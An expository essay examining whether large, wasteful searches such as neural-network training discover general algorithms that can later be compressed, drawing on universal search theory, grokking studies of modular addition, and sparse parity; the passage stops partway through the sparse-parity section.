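# Whether large-scale search discovers general algorithms that later compress into efficient forms

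## The hypothesis and how it can be tested

Much of machine learning produces procedures that nobody knows how to write by hand. An engineer defines a large space of possible procedures and a way to score them, then runs a process that keeps whatever improves the score. This process usually takes a lot of computation. Training a large neural network (a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters) can occupy thousands of processors for months. The resulting procedure may be much simpler than this effort suggests, and engineers can often make a version of it afterwards that needs less computation to run.

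The hypothesis is a generalisation of this observation. It is that a large, wasteful search can find a general algorithm that nobody wrote down, and that later optimisation can reduce that algorithm to a much more efficient form. If this is right, the size of a trained system is a poor guide to the complexity of its skill, and a skill that was very expensive to obtain may become cheap to copy and run.

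"Search" here means any process that tries or adjusts many candidates, guided by a score. It includes gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter of a network to reduce its error; reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that led to reward; tree search, which explores possible continuations, as a chess program does; and evolution over programs, which alters programs at random and keeps the best. A general algorithm is a procedure that gives right answers on inputs beyond those used to find it. For example, the school method of long addition, unlike a memorised list of sums, works on numbers the pupil has never seen. A general learning algorithm is a general algorithm that learns new tasks from data, such as a procedure that takes a few labelled pictures of any two kinds of object and works out how to tell them apart.

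The hypothesis contains a discovery claim (search finds the algorithm) and a reduction claim (later optimisation makes it efficient), and each could hold without the other. A search might find a general procedure that can't be made small because the task needs many separate facts, as translation needs a vocabulary. Engineers can also shrink a network that has only memorised its data, or one whose method people supplied. Even if both claims hold, the large search may have been unnecessary because someone could have trained the small form from the start, and much of the disagreement is about this possibility.

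Several terms from neural-network practice come up repeatedly in the evidence.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overparameterised | Having many more adjustable parameters than fitting the training data requires | A network with a million parameters and a thousand training examples |
| Weight decay | A training penalty that steadily shrinks parameters towards zero | A parameter that does nothing to lower the error fades away |
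| Grokking | A sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples | A network knows all its training sums, fails on other sums for thousands of steps, then gets nearly all of them right |
| Pruning | Removing parameters from a trained network while trying to keep its behaviour | Deleting the half of the parameters that lie closest to zero |
| Distillation | Training a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger model or slower process (the teacher) | A small language model copies the probabilities that a large one gives to each possible next word |
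| Direct training | Training the small or cheap form from scratch, with no large model or search to learn from | The same small language model learns from the original text alone |
| Meta-learning | Training over many tasks so that the network acquires a way of learning | A network practises on thousands of small sorting tasks and becomes quick at picking up the next one |
| In-context learning | Learning a new task from examples in the input, with no change to the parameters | Given three English words with their French equivalents, a model translates a fourth |

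### Branwen's version of the argument

The fullest informal statement of the idea is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The essay tries to explain GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had announced that May. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of its predecessor and was trained only to predict the next piece of text. Yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do.

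Branwen's explanation is that a big network holds very many smaller sub-models at once, and its output is something like their average. Sub-models that memorise pieces of the data or rely on superficial patterns are the quickest to learn, so they dominate early in training. They are also compact at first. Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a real addition procedure would occupy. But a table of memorised sums grows with every new sum, while the procedure stays the same size. On data as large and varied as a big slice of the internet, the memorising sub-model becomes bloated or inaccurate, and eventually the simplest sub-model that still predicts the data is one that does arithmetic. Branwen applies the same reasoning to learning whole tasks. If the text contains enough slightly different tasks, learning each one separately is wasteful,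 and a sub-model that works out the task from its context does better. On this account, GPT-2 was too small to learn such a sub-model, or had not trained for long enough.

A year later, in the newsletter issue *May 2021 News* (2021), Branwen summarized the view in one paragraph, which he called the Master Synthesis and offered as speculation. He proposed that intelligence is the execution of "small simplicity-weighted programs, best discovered by search over smooth loss landscapes". The loss is the error score, and the landscape is that score pictured as a height above every possible setting of the parameters. On a smooth landscape, a small change to the parameters makes a small change to the score, so training can reduce the loss step by step. Ordinary program code lacks this property, because changing one character usually breaks the program. On this reading, a large network is useful because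 it is easy to search, whatever the size of the program that training finds there. Branwen also invokes the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains from the outset a small subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone.

The reduction claim has much less argument behind it. The 2020 essay states almost in passing, when discussing the cost of scaling, that it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later made a related claim that language models must grow before they can shrink.

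Branwen raised the main difficulty himself when he asked why we train large models if "small models provably exist with the same performance". He called the matter heavily debated and suggested that the answer was some mixture of the research on distillation, lottery tickets, Bayesian networks and learned representations. A proof that a small network could perform as well with the right parameters does not provide a method for finding them. In a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), whose central proposal he rates as unlikely, he takes it as known that small networks can match large ones after very long training, though this uses computation inefficiently. If so, training a large network takes less computation to reach the algorithm but may not be the only way to reach it, which is a weaker position than the Master Synthesis might suggest.

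Branwen also gave reasons for doubting that text prediction would ever produce intelligence. Many algorithms are universal in theory but have constant factors so large that running them would require a computer bigger than the universe, and text prediction might have been another. It might have needed more text than exists. The networks might have kept absorbing surface detail indefinitely, or lacked an architecture capable of abstraction. Branwen concluded that GPT-3 had largely removed these doubts. GPT-3 did show that the search works at an affordable scale, but it did not show what the search had found, and in 2020 very few people had looked inside any network to check.

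More recently, Furman (2026), in *Deep Learning as Program Synthesis*, restated the discovery claim more sharply, as the view that deep learning works because it is a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. Furman reported that this idea is widespread among researchers at the leading AI laboratories, although few have written it down in full. To count as a program, in Furman's account, a solution must consist of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, because a piece that took in everything could be a lookup table. Furman is cautious about the evidence. Researchers have recovered clean and complete programs from a small number of networks, mostly in favourable settings. These cases establish that training can produce such programs, but how often it does so, and why gradient training should prefer simple programs at all, remain open questions.

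### Universal search

Branwen's remark about computers bigger than the universe refers to real mathematics, which is also the cleanest theoretical model of the hypothesis. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin stated that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a modest added term. He gave no indication of how to build such an algorithm, as *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) recounts, but the construction is short.

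Universal search applies to any problem whose answers are quick to check. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, gives the example of factoring, where finding a factor of a large number is hard but checking a proposed one takes a single division. Universal search runs every possible program in parallel, checks each output, and stops at the first correct answer. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a form in which a program of length L bits gets a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the total time, so each extra bit halves its share. (The shares add up to no more than one as long as no program is the beginning of another.) If some program of length L solves the problem in t steps, including the check, the whole search finishes within 2ᴸ × t steps.

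For example, a program that is 20 bits long and needs 1,000 steps gets one in every 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps of the search, so it reaches its thousandth step when the search has used about 1.05 billion in total. Once the program is known, running it again takes 1,000 steps, about a millionth of the number needed to find it. If it is then used a million times, the search adds only about 1,000 steps per use.

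No physical machine can run infinitely many programs side by side, so Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* gives a version that works in phases. In phase k, every program of length L up to k runs from the beginning for 2ᵏ⁻ᴸ steps. The 20-bit program first gets enough time in phase 30, when it is allowed 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps. That phase takes at most 1.07 billion steps and the 29 before it together take about as many, so the phased version at worst roughly doubles the total number of steps.

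The constant 2ᴸ does not depend on the input, so the method is within a constant factor of the best possible, but the constant is enormous. Schaul and Schmidhuber observe that for many problems the fastest program is unlikely to fit in fewer than about 50 bits, and 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵. On a machine that executes a billion steps a second, the search for the 20-bit program takes about a second. For programs of the same speed, the search takes about 36 years at 50 bits and about 4 × 10¹⁶ years at 100 bits, which is about as much information as twelve characters of plain text. Universal search therefore shows only that a blind search can find a procedure that takes far fewer steps than the search itself. It gives no reason to expect that gradient training, which makes small local adjustments and enumerates nothing, will find long programs in reasonable time.

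The search stops at the first correct answer, so the winning program may not be general. If the answer is short, a program that simply prints it may win. Requiring correct answers on many inputs at once can rule this out. A program that prints 100 stored answers of 10 bits each is more than 1,000 bits long, while a 20-bit procedure stays at 20 bits however many inputs are added, so the search gives the procedure vastly more time and it finishes first. Branwen's argument about the table of sums has the same structure, with the training of a network in place of enumeration. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, raise the corresponding worry for modern systems. They use the term "savant" for a model that, given unlimited computation and a reliable checker, can brute-force every answer without learning any strategy that transfers.

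Past experience can shrink the constant. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the best possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the training data share with the solution. In the running example, if earlier problems supply 10 of the program's 20 bits, the search takes about a million steps instead of a billion. Schmidhuber's older Optimal Ordered Problem Solver works on a similar principle, reusing programs that solved earlier problems. Schaul and Schmidhuber report that it learned a universal solver for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in a relatively short time, although other learning methods had repeatedly failed.

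Levin's method models only discovery, because it finds a short program directly, without first producing a bulky one. Hutter's algorithm is a better match for the reduction claim, since it starts with a correct specification or a known program, perhaps a very slow one, and searches for something faster. One process lists mathematical proofs and selects those showing that another program computes the same function within a stated time. A second process works out which of these programs has the lowest time bound on the current input. A third, with 80 per cent of the computing time, runs the best program found so far. If t is the proved time bound for any such program, the total running time is at most 5t, plus a term for computing the bound, plus a constant.

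The exponential factor has moved from a multiplier into that added constant without shrinking. With a proof only 100 bits long, the constant already exceeds 10³² steps. But a machine that remembers its progress through the proofs spends those steps only on first use, and every later run needs far fewer. Hutter asked whether searches for the asymptotically fastest program would yield programs that are fast at ordinary input sizes. He thought the evidence suggested they would yield slow ones, but allowed that this might reflect "our inability to do better".

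### Three costs that "compression" can lower

People use "compression" to mean reducing at least three different quantities: the number of bits needed to specify an algorithm (description length), the number of parameters in a network (size), and the computation used per answer. Reducing one can leave the others unchanged or increase them.

Testing whether a number is prime shows the conflict between description length and running time. A program that tries every possible divisor takes a few lines but may need up to a million divisions for a number near a trillion. A table with one bit for each number up to a trillion needs only one look-up but fills 125 gigabytes.

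Networks with the same number of parameters can also have different description lengths. Rounding each parameter from 32 bits to 4 cuts a network's description to an eighth without removing any parameters. A short program with a random seed can generate a network of a billion parameters, which would be useless but would have a tiny description. Size is also an unreliable guide to how much computation a model uses, because a model can write out many words of working before it answers. The computation for each word grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so a model with one billion parameters that writes 1,000 words of working does about ten times as much computation as a model with 100 billion that answers in one word.

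The trade-off between short and fast programs holds at any input size a person would care about, although a theorem by Hutter seems to contradict it. Hutter shows that among the programs that provably compute a given function, one is both about the shortest and about the fastest. This program is short because it contains only a compact specification of the function and instructions to search for a faster equivalent. The search adds a large constant to the running time, which becomes negligible only for very large inputs.

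None of these headings covers the cost of the search itself. If a company spends more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, that still counts as a reduction in running cost, even though the total bill went up.

### Four questions for any case

Any proposed example of the hypothesis has to face four questions, about generality, discovery, later reduction and necessity.

A procedure is general if it works beyond the data on which the search found it, and the further beyond, the more general it is. Suppose a network trains on a third of the sums of two numbers below 100 and then gets the remaining two-thirds right. It has generalised, but only within a table of 10,000 entries, and it might still fail on six-digit numbers. The standard is higher for a learning algorithm, because its new inputs are whole tasks.

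Testing for discovery means asking whether the search found the algorithm or whether people or the training data supplied it. This is hard to determine for language models because internet text contains explanations of long addition, so a model that adds correctly may have learned the method from a textbook. The small networks that learn modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) avoid this problem because, as Furman points out, their training data contained only questions and answers, not methods. People can also supply an algorithm through the design of the search. Schaul and Schmidhuber do so deliberately by giving short codes to instructions that they expect to be useful. They describe the trade-off as unavoidable, since a faster search requires a more biased, less general programming language. In the extreme case, the language contains only a single hand-written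 program, and the search has nothing left to find. Discovery is therefore a matter of degree, and it helps to know how much of the answer people built in before the search began.

To show that an algorithm was later compressed, a study must identify a more efficient form that appeared after the original and state which resource it uses less of. This claim is easy to overstate, because a student model that matches its teacher on a test may reproduce the teacher's answers without using its method, and may fail on unusual inputs where the teacher succeeds. Researchers therefore need to test generality again in the compressed form.

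Necessity is the hardest to settle. The test is to train the small form directly, with the same data and a fair amount of computation but no large model or search to learn from, and see whether it reaches the same solution. If it does, the large search was convenient but not necessary. If it succeeds only after far more computation, as Branwen thinks small networks do, the large search saved computation. If it fails, the large search may still not have been necessary. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, which carry more information than the correct answer alone. The student may outperform a directly trained model of the same size for that reason, and the teacher's size may have had little to do with it. Direct training may also fail only because nobody has yet found a good enough training method.

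## Modular addition: a general rule found after memorisation

In modular addition, sums wrap around at a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. The task is a good first test of the hypothesis because the networks that learn it are trained without any explanation of how to add and are small enough that researchers can examine their internal computations.

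In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the delayed jump in accuracy that the title names. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to fill in missing entries in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each network had about 400,000 parameters and received every number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half of the division table, or about 4,700 entries. It got nearly all of these right in under 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half showed very little improvement until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

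The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. With a large share, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rises more or less together. Near the minimum share, on a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. But for one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even with 95 per cent of the table. That formula is a few symbols long, so gradient training may not find a short rule in the time allowed even when one exists.

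### The rule inside the network

To find out what such a network has learned, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a transformer with a single layer and, going by its dimensions, about 227,000 parameters. It added numbers modulo 113, which allows 12,769 possible pairs. The team trained it on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800, with strong weight decay, and tested it on all the rest. The network quickly fitted its training pairs but did not generalise until around epoch 10,000. (An epoch is one pass through the training set, which in this case was also one training step.)

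The network adds by rotation. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, adding b to a means starting at a's position and turning through b's angle. A full turn leads back to the start, so sums above 112 wrap around automatically. The network does this in four steps.

1. It converts each input into a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes round the circle. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
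2. Its middle layers multiply these values together to get the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
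4. It adds up these scores over the five frequencies and gives the candidate with the highest total.

A smaller case, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7, is easy to work by hand. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum as (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), or about −0.22, and the second gives the sine as about 0.97. These are the coordinates of 102.9 degrees, or two sevenths of a turn, which is the position of 2. Step 3 then gives the scores for all seven candidates, which the table lists for frequencies 1 and 2.

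| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With 7 candidates, one frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but adding a second widens its lead over the nearest wrong answers from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 candidates, the extra frequencies are essential in practice, because at any single frequency the right answer scores 1 and the two closest wrong answers score 0.998. Different frequencies have different near misses, so when the scores are added, those of the wrong answers partly cancel while the right answer gains 1 from each frequency.

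Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its errors much worse. Keeping only those frequencies reduced its loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. This is very strong evidence of discovery, because the people who set up the training chose the task and the architecture but did not supply circles, sines or frequencies.

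The researchers used the same knowledge to track the rule's growth before it visibly affected test results. One of their measures is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output, which falls as the rule improves. Another is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are deleted. A memorised table spreads over all frequencies and still works after the deletion, so a rise in this loss means the network now depends on the rule even for pairs it once memorised. The researchers used the two measures to divide training into three phases.

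| Phase | Epochs | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without the key frequencies | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

A circuit here is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The circuit for the rule forms before accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. The jump comes during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that were interfering with the circuit's output. The sum of the squared parameters falls while the circuit forms and falls more steeply during cleanup.

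### Why the rule replaces the table

The rule has a shorter description than a memorised table, which is the advantage Branwen described. Each answer is one of 113 possibilities and takes about 6.8 bits, so a table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, and the answers to the training pairs alone take about 26,000. The rule takes a few lines of code. But gradient training does not measure description length, and the network keeps the same number of parameters throughout, so the shorter description must be linked to a lower training loss in some other way.

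Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the connection is parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by raising the score of the right answer. Larger parameters produce larger scores, but weight decay penalises large parameters. They call a circuit efficient if it produces a high score from a small norm. When a table and a rule both fit the training data, training can keep lowering the loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

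Whether memorising or the general rule is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example, so its norm rises with the size of the training set. The rule already covers the new examples, so its norm stays the same. Memorising is therefore more efficient for very small training sets, and the rule is more efficient above some critical size. The delay in generalisation arises because the rule, though more efficient once learned, takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues confirmed in a simple simulation that both the rule's efficiency and its slower learning matter. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, it never took over. When both circuits grew at the same speed, the network generalised without a delay.

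They tested the theory on real networks that add modulo 113. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. The norm these networks needed for a given score rose with the number of examples, but it stayed flat in networks that relied almost entirely on the rule.

The theory also predicts that a network that has learned the rule will lose it if further training uses fewer examples than the critical size. To test this, the team trained networks on the complete table until they were perfect, then continued with only part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell from near-perfect to near zero, which the team called "ungrokking". The collapse happened at the same size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicted, and similar collapses occurred on many other tasks. The theory is one of the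 few explanations of grokking to have predicted a new phenomenon before anyone had seen it, but it does not give the threshold in advance. For this task, the team estimated from experiment that the threshold was somewhat below 1,500 pairs.

There is less evidence about what happens near the threshold, where a table and a rule are about equally efficient. In theory, a network there can settle on a mixture of the two. Of 200 training runs just above the estimated threshold, at least six clearly did, including one that levelled off at 83 per cent accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. The random starting point also affects how efficient the table and the rule are, so the threshold varies from run to run.

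Ungrokking shows that further training can make a network lose a general algorithm it has already found. The network keeps the algorithm only while the training data make it the more efficient way to get the right answers.

### Measuring the compression

Parameter norm is only a stand-in for description length. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tried to measure description length itself by compressing networks as one compresses a file. An ordinary compression program works poorly on the raw parameters because most of their digits are noise left over from the random starting values and training. The researchers therefore first simplified each network by rounding its parameters and replacing its large matrices with simpler approximations, keeping a simplified version only if its loss stayed within a fixed tolerance of the original. An automated search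 looked for the settings that gave the smallest compressed file. The resulting descriptions were 30 to 40 times shorter than those from naive compression.

On modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the networks' compressed size rose while they memorised and fell as they generalised. Without any penalty on the parameters, the networks never generalised and their compressed size tended to stay high. The rise and fall persisted at other tolerances.

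The main curves, however, come from networks that DeMoss and colleagues trained with their own penalty, which pushes matrices towards the simple forms that their compression method exploits, so the penalty accounts for some of the fall. A cruder measurement, based on rounding alone, could not detect the pattern in networks that learned addition or subtraction with ordinary weight decay. No network shrank enough for standard theory to guarantee that it would do well on unseen pairs. The evidence for a fall is convincing, but the final files are still much longer than the few lines needed to write the rule.

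Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, instead counted how many separate linear functions a network pieces together. They moved gradually in a straight line from one input to another and checked whether the output also changed in a straight line. If it did, one linear function could serve both inputs. Repeating this for many pairs sorts the inputs into groups, and the effective number of groups is the linear mapping number. A network whose inputs fall into five equal and completely separate groups scores 5, and a purely linear network scores 1.

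In Liu and colleagues' network for addition modulo 31, this number fell steadily between memorisation, around step 200, and generalisation, around step 7,600. Its relationship to the loss on unseen pairs was also simpler than parameter norm's. But in a network trained to compare two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit, it rose again after generalisation and then fell, with turning points near 20 and 15. Liu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this network alternated between treating each digit as four cases and treating it as three, since the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have the same answer. If so, a network that has learned a general rule can still move temporarily to a less compact version of it.

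These falls in complexity may not show that the general algorithm itself became simpler, because they are measured across the whole network. At its most complex, the network holds a memorised table and perhaps the beginnings of a general rule, so most of the fall may come from discarding the table. Testing whether the rule was simplified requires examining that rule separately and establishing what form it took before the network generalised.

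### Whether the rule is there from the start

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, looked for the rule in networks that had only just memorised their training pairs. These networks were simpler than transformers, with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, and learned addition modulo 97 from 30 per cent of the table. Swaroop saved each network when it first reached 99 per cent accuracy on its training pairs, while it still got essentially none of the unseen pairs right. For every neuron, he read off the strongest frequency in its weights and the phases, which are the points along each wave where the weights start. He then replaced the weights with perfect waves of the same frequencies and phases. The rebuilt networks got about 85 per cent of the unseen pairs right.

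Swaroop found a more extreme result in networks trained to the end with 30 per cent of the training answers deliberately wrong. They never generalised, and scored 0.4 per cent on unseen pairs. After the same reconstruction they scored 95.8 per cent. He concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present rather than discovering it.

Swaroop may have put the algorithm there himself, because the perfect waves come from knowledge of the finished solution. When he applied the procedure to random weights, it got about one answer in 97 right, which is chance, so the frequencies and phases must carry real information. But the waves also gave every neuron the same strength and removed its bias, a constant that each neuron adds to its input. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases that the networks had learned, the accuracy of the rebuilt early networks fell from between 67 and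 86 per cent to between 37 and 63 per cent. The procedure also failed completely on networks that used tanh, a different activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output). Those networks seem to use a somewhat different rule. These results suggest that the main ingredients of the rule were in place at memorisation, though the network could not yet use them.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier with a more mathematical analysis. They studied small two-layer networks that add modulo 23. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which grow at different rates. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that the frequency with the best combination of initial size and phase alignment comes to dominate the neuron. They compare this competition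 to a lottery.

In their account of grokking, the network first fits the training pairs quickly, using what they call a "perturbed Fourier solution", meaning waves with a lot of clutter on top. It gets the training pairs and their mirror images right (3 + 8 if it has trained on 8 + 3), but no other unseen pairs. Next, weight decay shrinks the weaker frequencies in each neuron while the dominant one keeps growing, and the loss on unseen pairs drops sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly raises accuracy to 100%.

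In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the sum of squared parameters was already falling while the circuit formed, but in the networks of He and colleagues it was still growing when the loss on unseen pairs dropped. A shrinking norm therefore can't be what triggers generalisation in every case. The architectures and training sets differed, and nobody has yet run both analyses on the same network.

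If the 2026 papers are right, modular addition is a better example of the reduction claim than it seemed, because a rough and cluttered version of the rule exists early and later training turns it into a cleaner one. But under the hypothesis, compression follows search, and here the two overlap. Training both fits the data and trims the network from the beginning, and the rule becomes usable only because of the trimming.

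### Grokking without weight decay

A more basic objection is that compression may not be necessary. The best-known run by Power and colleagues, which took nearly a million steps, used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their theory and accept that it leaves their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient training already tends weakly towards efficient circuits and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. That would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking without eliminating it, but they did not test the idea.

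Other researchers, including Kumar and colleagues, explain the delay differently. In their account, as He and colleagues describe it, a network begins in a "lazy" regime, where it fits the data while its internal representation hardly changes, and later moves to a "rich" regime, where it learns new features. On this view, the delay is the time the network takes to start learning features, and the delay can occur without a penalty on the parameters.

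Results from other laboratories suggest that some penalty is usually needed in practice. Neither the transformer of Nanda and colleagues nor the networks of DeMoss and colleagues generalised without one. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) compared several kinds of network on addition modulo 97 and found that weight decay mattered more than architecture. Grokking occurred only within a narrow range of weight decay, because too little left the memorised answers in place and too much prevented the network from fitting the training pairs. The paper's headline finding that networks with four layers never grok depends on the set-up. All five runs failed in one set-up, but all five succeeded in another with wider layers, a quarter of the weight decay and a higher learning rate.

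The run without weight decay shows that a network can generalise late with no explicit pressure to shrink its parameters. Power and colleagues did not measure the network's complexity, so compression may still have occurred. The delay is also less important than the attention it has received suggests, because it disappears when there is enough data, and the network may still learn the same rule.

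### Different networks, different rules

Zhong and colleagues found that different architectures settle on different solutions to modular addition, nicknamed the "clock" and the "pizza" (cited in Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*). The clock is the rotation method described above.

The two-layer networks of He and colleagues use the same circles but work differently. In each neuron, the signal for the right answer is multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two inputs. At frequency 1 modulo 23, that factor is below 0.005 when the inputs are 11 apart, so neurons at this frequency contribute almost no signal for such a pair. The network compensates by spreading its neurons over all 11 available frequencies so that their errors cancel, which the team compares to a majority vote.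 When the inputs x and y differ, the output still has false peaks at 2x and 2y, each half as high as the true one. These do not affect the answer as long as the network picks the highest peak, but an exact rotation would not produce them.

Smaller variations depend on the components. Swaroop found that networks with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, have input weights close to square waves, which jump between two levels, whereas earlier studies had reported smooth curves. Kim and colleagues found smooth curves in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model was given pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. In the simplest version of the task, the model memorised first, generalised much later, and combined its inputs with the same trigonometric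 identities as the transformer.

So training on this task reliably produces periodic representations, but the exact algorithm depends on the architecture. This counts against any strong claim that training finds *the* simplest program for the data. It finds a program that the network being trained can implement efficiently, and the same program may be inefficient on a different network.

### How far the result carries

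The network learned a general rule, but only for addition modulo 113. It generalised from 30 per cent of a finite addition table to the other 70 per cent. It has inputs for exactly 113 numbers, and it can't add modulo 114 or accept a larger number. A person who understands modular addition can switch to a new modulus at once, whereas the network would need retraining.

Of the three quantities that compression can reduce, only description length fell. After cleanup, the transformer has the same number of parameters as before and still performs more than 200,000 multiplications for each answer. An ordinary program needs one addition, one comparison and sometimes a subtraction. Training does not automatically use the shorter description to produce a smaller network that needs less computation, so someone would have to build one.

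It is also unclear how much of this happens outside mathematics. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports delayed generalisation on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and the training set-up slightly unusual. Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect weaker effects in realistic systems. Modular addition has an efficient rule that forms slowly and an inefficient table that forms quickly, with nothing in between, so the change from one to the other is abrupt. A language model needs spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, and the circuits for these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how fast they form. Rules might still replace memorised answers in such a model, but many small replacements at different times would not produce a visible jump.

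Now that researchers understand the rule, they can build it into a network without a search. Swaroop built networks by hand from perfect waves with random phases, and with 512 neurons they were almost never wrong. With 96 neurons they got only about 65 per cent of sums right, while trained networks of the same width reached high accuracy, so training evidently arranges the waves better than chance. A hand-built network shows that a compact form exists, but building it relies on knowledge that came from studying trained networks. It is less clear whether training could have found the rule in a much smaller network, though Swaroop's networks with fewer than 96 hidden neurons did not reach high accuracy.

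## Sparse parity: whether the search has to be large

Modular addition doesn't show whether the search has to be large, because nobody has worked out the least computation needed to find its rule. Theorists have proved such a minimum for another task, sparse parity, and it applies to a broad class of learning methods. The solution to sparse parity is also tiny, which makes it the clearest example of a small solution that takes a lot of computation to find.

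*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as a light bulb with n switches. Flipping any one of k of them always changes whether the bulb is on, and the rest do nothing. The learner gets a list of random switch settings, each with the state of the bulb, and has to work out which switches matter. Mathematically, the switches are bits, and the label (the bulb's state) is the parity of the k hidden bits, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even.

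If six of 50 bits matter, there are 15,890,700 possible sets of six. Naming one of them takes about 24 bits, the same as three characters of plain text. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain, so after 34 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is below one in a thousand. The correct rule works on all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible settings, but only for this bulb.

Sparse parity is hard to search because a partly correct choice of bits predicts no better than an entirely wrong one. Suppose a learner picks five of the six right bits and one wrong one. Its prediction is right whenever the bit it missed equals the bit it wrongly included, which is half the time. A learner that picks six wrong bits is also right half the time, so the scores don't show which choice is closer.

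This is hard only for a learner that has to watch random settings. Someone who could flip the switches at will would need 50 flips. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out a shortcut that works even with random settings. If every label is correct, the examples form a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly by Gaussian elimination, removing one unknown at a time. The shortcut fails if a small share of the labels are wrong, and researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k.

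### Why averages reveal so little

Gradient training can't use the shortcut even when the labels are perfect, because it works from averages. At each step, it estimates how the average loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Theorists model this as a statistical query algorithm, in which each query can return the average of any function of the examples, but with some error. If the size of that error is fixed, the algorithm needs on the order of nᵏ queries to learn a sparse parity.

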